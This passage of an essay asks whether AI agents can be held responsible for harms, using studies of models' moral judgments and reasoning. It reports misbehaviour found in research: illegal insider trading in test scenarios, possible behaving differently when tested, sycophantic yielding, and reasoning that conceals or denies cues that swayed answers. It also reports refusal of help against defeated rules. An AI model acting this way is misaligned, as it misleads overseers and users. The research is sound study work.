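| Llama 3.3 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 73 |
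| Mistral Large | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 46 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 75 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 97 |

Kimi K2.6 did best on average and GPT-5.4 worst. The last column gives each model's biggest gap between two wordings of the same dilemma at the same level. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a gap of 99 percentage points, which means it almost always acted under one wording and almost never under the other. The biggest gap was more than 50 points for eight of the nine models.

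Doing well on one dilemma did not predict doing well on another. Gemini scored 0.99 on the spill dilemma but 0.21 on the data policy dilemma. Several smaller models scored nearly perfectly on the spill dilemma by doing what the engineer asked at every level of harm and changing course only when an extra fact settled the question.

The averages over wordings look much more orderly than the results for individual wordings. Only five of the 27 combinations of model and dilemma scored below 0.9 on monotonicity. Claude recommended the upgrade in 96% of runs when it was cheapest and in 2% when it cost half the customer's pension. GPT-5.4 also recommended it less often as the price rose, but more often again at the highest price. On the data policy, the sensitivity of the data had little effect on most models' answers, and six of the nine models scored below 0.20 on decisiveness.

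Claude and Kimi were the most consistent on the open dilemma, though they took opposite sides. Claude disclosed the details almost every time, while Kimi followed the company's preference in 85 to 90% of runs. Claude still insisted on disclosing them after the legal team had said that the internal documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online. GPT-5.4 wavered on the open dilemma but chose correctly whenever an extra fact settled it. Evidently, an agent can have a steady preference without being easy to correct, and vice versa.

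If the pension agent behaved like most of these models, an investigator could truthfully report that it stops fewer payments as hardship increases. But that report would describe its average over many phrasings, and the agent read only one version of the woman's file. She might have kept her pension if the clerk had worded the note about her medicine differently.

### Insider trading, and the meaning of zero

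Libert and colleagues also reran a scenario published by other researchers in 2024, in which an agent trading shares can break the law by using inside information. They varied the wording, the formatting and the names of the agent, company, manager, traded stock and tools, and ran each variant 300 times on seven models. Llama 3.3 broke the law in none of the runs under some company names and in 88.7% under others. Three other models had lawbreaking rates that differed by 48.7 to 71.3 percentage points between variants. Changes to wording and sentence structure generally had the largest effects.

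Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B did not break the law once in 27,000 trials. These models may reject insider trading however it is presented, which would be the kind of firm disposition the experiments were designed to detect. But they may have learned in training to recognise this scenario and refuse. In that case the refusal might not carry over to an unfamiliar crime, and the models would resemble an agent that reacts to a certain string of characters. We can't tell from these trials which explanation is right, because every variant kept the structure of the published scenario. Models that behave differently when they detect a test could also produce this result.

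GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, later models from two of the same developers, were very sensitive to wording in the new dilemmas, which is slight evidence for recognition. But the dilemmas have two defensible answers, while insider trading is plainly illegal. A person can be firmly opposed to fraud and still waver over whether to defy a manager during a chemical spill. A new scenario involving an equally clear crime would be a better test.

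Temperature also affected some models. DeepSeek V3.1 traded illegally in 5.3% of runs at a temperature of zero and in 53.3% at 0.6, while the three models that never broke the law refused at every temperature. Repeated batches of 300 runs at the same temperature differed by 3 to 10 percentage points, even at zero. If the pension agent were like DeepSeek, whoever set its temperature could have made harsh decisions ten times as common without changing its instructions. This is a good reason to attribute such a tendency to the deployment configuration and not to the model alone.

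### Retelling everyday disputes

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested many more cases in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, using 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. One model altered each post in 11 ways, and four others, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, said who was at fault. Two reviewers checked 100 of the altered posts and agreed that all kept the original conflict. Overall, 12.4% of verdicts changed. The researchers also tried different ways of asking for a verdict on 100 of the original posts.

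| Change | Verdicts that differed |
|---|---|
| None (the same post again) | 8.3% |
| Small edits, such as a detail about the weather | 7.5% |
| A line suggesting who is to blame | 10.8% |
| A different narrative viewpoint | 24.3% |
| Explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to a separate system message | 22.5% |
| No instruction to give a verdict | 55.0% |

So small edits made no more difference than asking again. The added lines are harder to interpret, because they may contain moral information. In one post, a man questions his girlfriend's decision to drink tea with caffeine, which tends to make her anxious. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him. The facts of the quarrel were the same, but his confidence may be evidence of how he treats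 her.

The effect of viewpoint is harder to justify. Retelling a post in the third person changed 27.3% of verdicts. Some of these changes could be reasonable, since a careful reader might trust a neutral narrator more than a party to the quarrel. Still, a pension agent like this could treat the woman's need for medicine differently depending on whether it read her own letter or an officer's summary. Moving the instructions adds no moral information, yet it changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts.

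Altering the post changed 54% of the verdicts in which a model had originally blamed nobody, compared with 8.9% of those in which it had blamed only the other person. Each model's own verdicts also varied most on the posts where alterations were most likely to change them. We would expect this from an agent that weighs considerations, since small changes matter most when the two sides are nearly balanced. Four models built to reason before answering still changed 19.4% of their verdicts when van Nuenen and Sachdeva varied how they asked for a verdict.

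### Smells, moods and other distractions

Psychologists have reported that people are more helpful near the smell of cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. *Situationists* take such results to show that circumstances explain much of what we attribute to character. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tested for the same effect in language models by placing a short pleasant, neutral or unpleasant story before a moral choice. For example, the model might read about a picnic or a foul smell before deciding whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run.

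Unpleasant stories generally made models less likely to follow the moral rule. For Llama 3.2 3B, the probability fell by more than 30 percentage points on average, even in clear cases. That figure exaggerates the effect of mood, because any story made this model less likely to follow the rule. Compared with neutral stories, the largest average drop from unpleasant ones was a little over 10 points. Three of the four models were very small. GPT-4.1, the only large one, was less affected, and many of the effects on it were not statistically significant.

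Telling models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, though reasoning before answering reduced the effect. One model may have misunderstood the task. It wrote in its reasoning that an earlier experience with an untidy roommate "might influence their decision", which suggests that it was predicting what the user would do. If so, its answer is weak evidence of what the model itself values.

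Shaw and colleagues conclude that it may be more productive to hold designers, developers and users responsible than to hold the models responsible. Their experiments give developers a good reason to keep distractions out of a model's input, but sensitivity to distractions doesn't by itself show that the model isn't responsible. We wouldn't hold a bakery responsible for a passer-by's decision just because the smell of baking influenced it. Some critics of situationism also doubt the experiments that report such effects in people.

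### Yielding to pressure

Models also change their verdicts to suit the person they are talking to, a tendency researchers call *sycophancy*. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) tests seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, by comparing their independent judgment of an act with what they told the user who had done it. All seven switched from blaming the user to clearing them more often than the reverse.

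A model may change its verdict under pressure without being sycophantic. The user may have offered a good argument, or the verdict might have changed if the question were simply repeated. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) describes a way to control for the second possibility. The experimenters write a verdict into the conversation as the model's own earlier answer, add either a line of pressure or a neutral line, and then ask for a final answer. They count only the difference between the two conditions as yielding.

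Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, used 78 moral dilemmas to test which kinds of pressure change a model's position. In one study they kept a suggested position the same but changed how they introduced it. When they falsely told GPT-4o that the position was its own previous answer, it came to prefer that position to its original one in about 90% of trials, compared with 29% when they said that some people found it reasonable. Newer models switched much less often after the false attribution, at rates from 12% for GPT-5.4 to 42% for Qwen 3.7 Max. But when a model did adopt the position, it kept it after an argument for its original view in 26% to 86% of trials, depending on the model.

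This would matter in the pension office, where an agent might read its own earlier notes on a file. If software had wrongly recorded that the agent suspected fraud last week, the agent might defend a suspicion it had never had, and its apparently settled attitude would come from the log.

In another study, Wang and Koch had three copies of the same model argue with a fourth. The more capable models usually kept their position when two of the three opposed them. When all three opposed them, they gave way in 41.5% of trials, compared with 91.5% for the two less capable models. So the more capable models' verdicts did not simply follow the majority, whose size is often a poor reason to adopt its view.

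An ideal agent would accept good corrections and resist bad ones. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, measured this by dividing the rate at which models corrected a wrong answer under helpful pressure by the rate at which they abandoned a right one under misleading pressure. For nine mostly older models, the ratio averaged 1.58 on factual questions and 1.04 on moral ones. The moral ratio could mean that the models couldn't tell good moral pressure from bad. But we would also expect a ratio near 1 if the models' own judgments bore no relation to the supposedly correct answers, because the labels "helpful" and "misleading" would then be arbitrary relative to those judgments. Before any pressure, the models agreed with the supposedly correct moral answers only 50.3% of the time, on questions with two options.

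Training a model to be consistent may not make its judgments independent of how a case is told. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports that such training made a model more decisive but barely changed how often it sided with whichever party was telling the story (45.3% before and 44.0% after). Its rate of accepting the user's framing rose from 5.2% to 7.5%. Libert and colleagues similarly worry that developers who trained models to score well on their conditions might get rigid rule-followers.

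### When the reasons do change, and how people compare

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) altered 302 dilemmas in ways they considered morally relevant. Each dilemma offers a choice between following a moral rule and breaking it, for example by killing a gang leader to save hostages. Sauter and Schirmer spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or turned strangers into the agent's family. Nearly all of the 22 models became more likely to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. The study averaged results across several question formats and both orders of the options, so the way the questions were presented is unlikely to explain the shifts.

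How many of these shifts count as responses to reasons depends on one's moral views. Many people think we owe more to our families, so they would count a family tie as a reason, but a vivid description of suffering may add no new fact. Shaw and colleagues treated emotional colouring as a distraction, though in their study it came from an unrelated story. An investigator has to decide which facts matter morally before she can say whether an agent has responded to them.

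Sauter and Schirmer also gave 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people, whose answers shifted by 8.3 points when the benefits were explicit, 10.5 when the suffering was vivid and 12.2 when family was involved. These shifts were about as large as the models', although most models shifted most when the benefits were explicit. A model that agreed with people on the original dilemmas did not necessarily shift as they did.

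People's moral choices can also change with wording that gives them no new reason to choose differently. Some people choose differently in a foreign language, often favouring the greater good more. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) reports a comparable effect in nine models. Translating a dilemma between English and Chinese changed the rate of harsh verdicts by 3.5 points on average, and changing the language in which the model reasoned changed it by 7.2. If framing effects of this size ruled out responsibility, they would also rule it out for most people in most cases.

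However, Kim and Flanigan cite a 2025 finding by Cheung, Maier and Lieder that models show stronger versions of some human biases, including a tendency for yes-or-no phrasing to change moral decisions. Nobody has tested people on Libert and colleagues' paraphrases, so we don't know whether any human judgment would swing by 99 points.

Even the figures for models and people that look comparable measure different things. An experimenter can run one model 100 times on the same file, erasing its memory each time, but a person remembers the first answer and tries to be consistent with it. Sauter and Schirmer therefore pooled their respondents and treated them as one person. A 12-point shift in such a pool could mean that everyone became slightly more willing to break the rule, or that about an eighth of them changed their minds completely. The fairest comparison would probably be with one official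 who handles many similar files over several months without noticing that some are reworded copies.

### What the tests leave out

Most of these experiments force a choice between fixed options. The pension agent would have others, such as telephoning, asking a colleague or stopping half the payment, and an agent that wavers between two bad options may reliably choose a good third one. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's results suggest that fixed options affect the answers. When they gave models a post without asking for a verdict, the share of answers that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and about a fifth gave no verdict. Some of this difference may come from the classification, since two people sorting such answers into the five categories agreed only 66% of the time. Libert and colleagues' agents could at least wait for a human, as a cautious official often would.

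Libert and colleagues' test also used only three dilemmas, which they acknowledge is very few, and they warn against using the scores to rank models. Developers have since released successors to most of the models in these experiments. Newer models seem better at resisting some kinds of pressure, but they may not be steadier in every way. GPT-5.4 was the best of Wang and Koch's eight models at resisting false claims about its previous answers, but it came last in Libert and colleagues' test.

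### Noise around a pattern, or no pattern

Libert and colleagues offer two explanations for the instability. The model may have a policy that wording obscures, or it may have no policy behind its verdicts, because a system that predicts text always responds to surface features of its input. They think their data fit both explanations.

If an agent has no underlying policy, we can learn very little from a harsh decision about how the agent evaluates hardship. Even if it has one, some harsh decisions may be slips that depart from that policy.

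The second explanation is hard to accept as a general account. Models' average verdicts usually moved in an orderly way as the stakes rose, and small edits to the Reddit posts made no more difference than chance. Verdicts also changed most easily when the original judgment had assigned no blame. These results suggest that morally relevant facts influence the verdicts, at least in some kinds of case. But we can't assume the first explanation holds for any particular agent, because models that did well on one dilemma did badly on another.

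An agent might have a policy even if its ordinary verdict reveals little about it. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) compares a model's choice under no influence with its choices under matched influences towards each option. The model's original preference explained only a limited share of its response to these influences. Two agents that both telephone the pensioner could therefore differ greatly in what would make them stop her payment.

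In the woman's case, an investigator could write her file in twenty ways without changing the facts, and run each version many times in the office's own configuration. If the agent stopped the payment in nearly every run of every version, but telephoned when the file was changed to make her need more urgent, the investigator would have good evidence that the stop came from a settled way of weighing suspicion against hardship. If the agent stopped the payment in ten versions and telephoned in the other ten, the investigator could say at most which group the original file belonged to.

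## Experiments that compare choices across different cases

An agent with a settled way of weighing reasons should be predictable across different kinds of cases. For example, someone who knows how a pensions officer weighs hardship against rules in fraud cases can often predict what she will do about a late form or an overpayment, even if he has never seen her handle one. Rewording one file can't test for this, because an agent could treat every version of a fraud file alike and still give hardship a completely different weight in an overpayment case. Some researchers therefore compare a model's choices in cases that have little in common, and ask whether the same way of weighing reasons could have produced them.

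### Turning choices into a scale of values

In a forced-choice experiment, the experimenter describes two states of the world and asks the model which one it prefers, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. She repeats the question many times and swaps the order of the options in half of the trials. A forced choice avoids a problem with asking a model to rate how much it values something from 1 to 10. Lazar points out that models lean towards particular numbers because those numbers are common in their training data.

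Suppose an AI model chooses a new clinic for a village over a new library in 90% of trials, and the library over a free lunch in 80%. The Bradley-Terry model can turn these rates into scores, as it did with the judges' votes on moral analyses. If the lunch scores 0, the library scores about 1.4 and the clinic about 3.6, so the AI model should choose the clinic over the lunch about 97% of the time. If it usually chose the lunch instead, its preferences would run in a circle, and no set of scores would fit them well. Economists call scores of this kind *utilities*.

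In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues made language models choose between outcomes from a set of 510 in 30 categories, ranging from sums of money to changes in American law. According to *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026), they claimed that the models' preferences stayed stable when questions were repeated, fitted a utility function, and were rarely circular (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A). They also claimed that larger and more capable models were more coherent. If they are right, language models have something like a system of values, and a harmful decision might be traceable to it.

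Ajayi and colleagues were not convinced, citing the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs's argument that one can always fit utilities to choices someone has already made. The harder test is whether the same values show up in choices about new outcomes.

### Ladders of better and worse outcomes

Ajayi and colleagues based their test on the idea that if a model prefers outcome A to outcome B, it should also prefer a version of A with more of whatever makes A attractive to B. They took 146 of Mazeika's outcomes and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, making seven-rung ladders. GPT-5.5 then checked that the rungs were in a clear order, and 100 ladders passed.

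The table below shows an invented ladder for the pension office. Each rung is compared with the same alternative, in which a fraudster takes £2,000 from the office. The last two columns show how often two agents prefer each rung to that loss.

| Rung | A payment arrives late, and the pensioner... | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dies | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | suffers a permanent disability | 0% | 0% |
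| 3 | spends a month in hospital | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | spends a night in hospital | 10% | 35% |
| 5 | feels ill at home for a day | 60% | 20% |
| 6 | worries for an hour | 95% | 95% |
| 7 | doesn't notice | 100% | 100% |

The first agent passes. The second fails because it accepts a night in hospital more often than a day of feeling ill at home, as the price of stopping the same fraud. In symbols, a model passes on a ladder and a fixed alternative if its rates satisfy

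*p*₁ ≤ *p*₂ ≤ … ≤ *p*₇

Each model compared every rung with each of 30 fixed alternatives 20 times. This produced 3,000 sets of seven rates per model. A model's score is the percentage of its sets that pass.

| Model | Score without reasoning (%) | Score with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 | 70.7 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
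| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GLM-4.5 before post-training | 10.1 | not tested |

When the models compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, they agreed with its order about 97% of the time on average, so the failures don't seem to come from misunderstanding the ladders. Larger models weren't always more coherent, since GPT-5.4 Mini beat the full GPT-5.4 in both conditions. Reasoning before answering helped all three GPT-5.4 models a lot, but GLM-4.5 did worse with it.

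Ajayi and colleagues think a coherent agent would score close to 100%, which is a very strict standard because one small dip is enough to fail a set. An agent that got each of the six steps up the ladder right 95% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about 74% of sets. On a looser test, knowing the rung helped predict held-out choices for about 95% of model-ladder combinations. So the models' preferences broadly follow the ladders, and the dispute with Mazeika is partly about how much disorder preferences can have and still count as a system of values.

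The test is also too lenient because, like Libert and colleagues' measure of monotonicity, it passes a model whose rates never change. This matters for the top score because Claude Opus 4.6 had notably flat rates. With reasoning switched on, it showed a statistically reliable upward trend in only 58% of sets, the lowest figure for any model. Flat rates may be sensible when the fixed alternative is much better or much worse than every rung, but they don't show that the model responds to what changes along the ladder.

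The base model's 10% is also hard to interpret. It suggests that post-training creates most of the order in a model's preferences, but the base model's choices were not random, since the rung helped to predict them on 99 of the 100 ladders. Ajayi and colleagues say in an appendix that the base model's trend was strong but in the wrong direction, although another of their tests, which detects only upward trends, was positive for 87% of its sets. They also scored this model by a different method, using the probabilities it gave to the two answers.

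Coherence varied by subject. With reasoning, the models averaged 89% on ladders about life and species but 39% on personal freedom. These categories contain only four and three ladders respectively, so the gap could easily be due to the particular ladders used. Lazar suspects, but hasn't yet tested, that post-training brings out one persona, which has coherent preferences on subjects close to its training and reverts to something more chaotic elsewhere. If he is right, a pension agent trained on many cases of weighing fraud against illness might handle them coherently but have no settled view about a pensioner's religious objection to photographs.

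### Stated values and conduct

Even perfectly ordered answers would be evidence only of a model's stated preferences. Lazar says he doesn't expect models' real choices to match their answers in these experiments. *Do LLMs Have Desires* tested whether the outcomes models choose in pairwise comparisons also work as incentives. Offering a model a high-utility outcome did not raise its performance above the baseline, although prompts about effort or the model's role easily raised it. The models' stated preferences may therefore not reflect strong desires.

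*Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings* used a test closer to actual behavior, with 43,960 chat questions that each give a model a chance to express one of two values. In the resulting rankings, for example, respect for copyright is very high for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but not for Grok-4. The rankings sometimes predicted how models behaved on a separate set of ordinary tasks, but not consistently.

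Researchers have also given models personality and values questionnaires written for people. These have the additional problem that post-training usually produces a persona that describes itself as considerate, so a model may agree that it cares about others however it handles a pensioner's file. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) cites several studies, including one by Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in which models' stated values differed from their choices in scenarios. An investigator would therefore learn more about how the pension agent weighs hardship from a hundred of its decisions than from a questionnaire.

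### Rules that no longer deserve obedience

Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, tested whether models treat a rule differently when it serves no purpose, as an officer who understands why her office has rules would. They used 1,290 requests for help with evading a rule. In the control cases, the rule is fair and the user has no good excuse. In the others, there is good reason not to follow the rule: the people who made it had no right to, they apply it unfairly, its content is unjust or absurd, or the user has a strong case for an exception. Their examples of absurd rules include a workplace ban on wearing red that has no safety or branding reason, and a city's order to sort recycling into five categories when all of it goes to the same landfill.

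The study tested 18 model configurations from seven families. On average, they gave usable help in 24.6% of cases with a defeated rule and 4.2% of control cases. Otherwise they refused outright or offered something else, such as sympathy or a legal route. So whether the rule was defeated made some difference, but usually not enough to change what the model did.

The model families differed a great deal. The GPT-5.4 models helped with only 8 to 11% of defeated rules, and reasoning made almost no difference. Grok-4 helped with 58%, but it also helped with a third of the control cases, and Pattison and colleagues describe it as permissive rather than discriminating. Its rates for the two kinds of rule still differed by 24.5 percentage points, slightly more than the average model's. The researchers think Claude and Gemini did best, though no model helped often against bad rules while helping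 very rarely against good ones.

In more than half of the refusals involving defeated rules, the model discussed whether the rule deserved obedience. Pattison and colleagues conclude that models often see the problem and refuse anyway. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, such a model would be receptive to the reasons against the rule but not very reactive to them. However, GPT-5.4 classified the responses, and human reviewers found that it credited models with this kind of discussion too readily.

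Other factors may also explain the refusals. More than half of the cases with a defeated rule called for information that could be dangerous in itself, such as how to bypass a security system. Models refused less often in the remaining cases, but still in 59.6% of them. The models also had only the user's account to go on. People with a grievance often describe fair rules as absurd, so a careful human adviser might also decline to help, though the study didn't test human advisers.

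Lazar thinks the GPT models' refusals probably come from OpenAI's guidelines for its models' behaviour. If so, these models are a bit like a clerk who stops a pension because the manual requires it. But the clerk could ignore the manual, whereas training has made the rule part of how the models respond. Refusing could then be a stable disposition of the models even though OpenAI chose it, but it would be weaker evidence of their own judgment about which rules deserve respect.

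All of these cases involve helping someone else break a rule. They don't show what the pension agent would do if the office told it to suspend anyone who failed to collect a form from a branch that closed last year.

### Blame without consequences

Hosseini and colleagues studied a different gap between what models recognise and what they do. In their scenario, two patients need the same kidney. Patient A has never damaged his health, while Patient B has, for example by drinking heavily. They asked 12 models questions from an earlier study of people, testing seven of the models both with and without reasoning.

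Models and people gave almost the same average rating of Patient B's responsibility for his behaviour (4.43 and 4.42 out of 5), but they disagreed about who should get the kidney. When Patient B had given up the harmful behaviour, 67.6% of people still chose to give the kidney to Patient A. Models did so in 9.4% of trials with reasoning and 24.7% without, and mostly preferred to decide at random. Asked whether it would be unfair to decide based on Patient B's behaviour, models rated their agreement at 5.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.9 for people.

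Hosseini and colleagues mainly interpret these results as a stable commitment to equal treatment. At one point they also describe a deficit in turning moral knowledge into action, which would mean that the models knew what Patient B deserved but failed to act on it. The first interpretation fits the results better. One can consistently think that a man is responsible for his liver or kidney disease and that a hospital should not hold it against him. The models' choices would conflict with their answers only if they had answered that responsibility was a reason to lose treatment, and they answered that it wasn't.

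The pattern also held under changes that would probably have disrupted a superficial one. Most models still preferred to decide at random when the researchers reworded that option, and when the treatment was for lung cancer or a hip replacement. The models also responded to at least one morally relevant fact, whether Patient B could have known the risks. They held him much less responsible if he couldn't have, while people's ratings hardly changed.

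Some models behaved differently. Llama 4 Scout almost always chose Patient A. Without reasoning, Claude Haiku decided at random in every kidney and lung cancer trial but gave the hip replacement to Patient A in 85% of trials. This apparent inconsistency may be reasonable, because smoking does not cause the disease in the hip case but does make recovery from surgery harder. A doctor might therefore take smoking into account without blaming anyone.

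This result is a reason not to infer the agent's decision in the pension case from its judgment of the woman. The agent might think she was careless not to tell the office about her new phone, and still refuse to count this against her. The result is also limited to answers that models gave while playing participants in a study, with no real kidneys at stake.

### How stable people are

Models' choices vary a lot between cases, but so do people's. Walter Mischel reported weak correlations between people's behavior in different situations, which became a main support for situationism. John Doris developed the argument in *Lack of Character* (2002). He cites a 1973 experiment in which John Darley and Daniel Batson sent theology students past a man slumped in a doorway. Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those running late. Few of the students would have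 said that being on time matters more than helping a man who may be seriously ill. Doris took such results as evidence that most people lack broad traits such as compassion.

Mischel and Yuichi Shoda later argued that much of this variation is part of a person's character. With Jack Wright, they recorded how aggressively children at a summer camp behaved in several kinds of situation, such as when another child teased them or an adult warned them. Two children could be equally aggressive on average even though one lashed out mainly at other children and the other mainly at adults. Many of the children kept the same pattern over the summer. On this view, a trait is a set of "if ... then" statements, such as "if another child teases him, he hits out" and "if an adult warns him, he goes quiet".

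Claude Haiku's choices could be such a profile. It chooses at random between two patients when a bad habit caused one patient's disease, but favours the other patient when the habit makes treatment less likely to work. But a list like this, like a narrow trait invented to explain a single act, describes a disposition only if it also fits new cases.

An investigator could check this in the pension office by randomly splitting the files in half. Suppose that in the first half the agent suspends payments in 90% of files with a new device, 20% with a change of address, 60% with a new bank account and 10% with a late form. If the rates in the second half are 80%, 30%, 50% and 20%, the agent has a fairly stable profile. If they are 60%, 70%, 20% and 30%, the agent is just as harsh on average, but the investigator has no profile to attribute to it.

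Even a stable profile might not be a way of weighing reasons. Mischel and Shoda described situations by what they mean to the person, and being teased is at least an understandable reason for a child to get angry. Libert and colleagues found a model whose willingness to trade illegally depended on the company's name. If that dependence were perfectly reliable, the model would have an "if ... then" profile, but nobody could understand it as a view about insider trading.

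### Whether the same standard would excuse people

If responsibility required near-perfect coherence, most people would probably not be responsible for anything. Lazar accepts that people are rarely coherent, but replies that institutions that hold people to account and the reactions of those around them, among other things, keep human incoherence in check. He adds that human limits shouldn't set our ambitions for AI. This is a good reason to demand more coherence from a machine before trusting it with pensions, but it doesn't show that a machine needs more coherence than a person to be responsible for a harm.

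How much the variation matters depends on the theory of responsibility, as it did for the nurse who slapped a patient. Hume would find it hard to blame a theology student who stops to help or walks past depending on how much time he has, but Fischer and Ravizza could blame him, as could Scanlon and Smith.

Apart from Hume's, these theories don't require an agent to weigh considerations the same way on every subject. If the pension agent treats suspicion and hardship consistently across fraud files, its incoherent views about religion or personal freedom don't count against tracing the woman's suspension to that pattern. But if it ranks a night in hospital above a day in bed in one file and below it in the next, the inconsistency is in the same pattern to which an investigator would want to trace her missed medicine.

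## Whether the reasons a model states are the reasons it acts on

Researchers can infer how a model weighs reasons by rewording or comparing cases and observing its choices. Reading what the model writes would be much quicker. Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer, and the pension agent also left a log entry, "protecting the customer". Such writing helps an investigator only if it accurately reflects the considerations that produced the choice. Researchers test this by planting a cue that sways the model's answer, by altering its written reasoning, or by training known preferences into it and asking it to report them.

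### Planting a cue

Turpin and colleagues published the best-known early version of the cue test in 2023. In some of their experiments, they showed a model several worked multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always (A). This made the model more likely to choose (A) on a new question, but its written reasoning defended the choice on other grounds and didn't mention the pattern. Even *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, a critical essay on this literature, accepts that the result refutes a simple picture in which the question leads to the reasoning and the reasoning alone leads to the answer. ("CoT" is short for "chain of thought", the usual name for a model's written reasoning.)

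In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue in only 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Chen and colleagues also found that when training rewarded models for exploiting cues, they learned to exploit them but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Older models may have mentioned cues even less often, since Chua and Evans (2025) found in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* that reasoning models mention them significantly more often than models without this training.

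Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 exam questions without a cue and then with each of six cues, all pointing to the same wrong answer. In 10,276 cases the model switched to that answer. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the written reasoning depended on the cue in 69.7% of these cases, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly double its score in the earlier study. Young thinks the reasons for the increase may include more explicit cues, changes to the model and a different standard of judging.

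How faithfulness is judged matters a lot. Young used a second method that counted the reasoning as faithful if it contained certain keywords and otherwise had three other models vote on it.

| What the cue told the model | Faithful according to the judge (%) | Faithful according to keywords and votes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| It gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9 | 97.3 |
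| The question's formatting tags list this answer as correct | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone found this answer by breaking into the answer key | 79.4 | 88.4 |

The models' reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor, but the judge rated it as relying on him in only about half of the cases. Presumably many rationales included his opinion and a promise to work the problem out independently, then ended in agreement with him.

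The low figure for earlier conversations is a problem for the pension office. Wang and Koch's results suggest that the agent might adopt a suspicion the file wrongly attributed to it. If it did, it would probably not mention the record in its reasoning.

Users often see less of a model's reasoning than the judge did. A keyword search found the cue in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. The models were instructed to select exactly one answer, and a model that replies with a single letter isn't hiding anything, though Young suspects that models suppress what they have recognised. Still, the pension log is much more like a final answer than like the reasoning before it, so an office that wants to know why its agent stopped a payment should keep the reasoning as well as the log.

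### Asking whether the cue mattered

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) found that 11 models mentioned cues unprompted in only 20.7% of trials. When asked afterwards whether they had noticed any hints, the models said yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta concludes that they had noticed the cues and chosen not to report them.

A model that reports the cue when asked afterwards may not have used it in its reasoning. The question and its cue were still in the model's input when the follow-up came, so it could have found the cue then. The follow-up also encourages the model to say yes. When Mehta instructed models to check for hints and report them, they reported hints in 68.2% of control questions that contained none, and their accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points. Telling them that researchers were monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference.

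*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* examined a similar question about moral choices, such as whether to save a group of young people or a group of old people. Some cues backfired. For example, a sentence in favour of saving the old could make a model save the young more often. In 78% of the trials with a significant backfire, the model identified the cue but denied that it had affected the choice. DeepSeek was an exception. It had few backfires in the experiment on whom to save, but in 92% of them it said the cue had pushed it away from the option the cue favoured.

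Many of the denials could still be true of the individual choice. Suppose a sentence in favour of the old lowers the rate at which a model saves the old from 50% to 35%, and never leads it to save the old when it would otherwise have saved the young. In 100 trials, the model saves the young 65 times, and it would have made 50 of those choices without the sentence. A denial of any influence in every trial would be wrong about only 15 choices. The denials would misdescribe the model's general tendency even though most were correct about the particular choice.

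### What a missing mention shows

Suppose a cue changes a model's answers to 40 out of 100 questions, and the model mentions the cue in its rationales for 10 of those 40. Its acknowledgement rate is 25%. Someone who relied on the rationales would not know that the cue had changed the other 30 answers, which is a serious problem if those answers are decisions about people's pensions.

The 75% figure covers only the 40 answers that the cue changed, not the 60 that it didn't, and it doesn't directly measure explanations for questions without a planted cue. It therefore doesn't show that 75% of the model's ordinary explanations are false. Some of the 40 answers may also have changed by chance. If 8 of them would have switched to the same option on a second try without the cue, and the model mentioned the cue in none of those 8, then it mentioned the cue in 10 of the 32 explanations for answers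 the cue really changed, or 31%. The model may also have mentioned the cue in some of those 10 explanations without relying on it.

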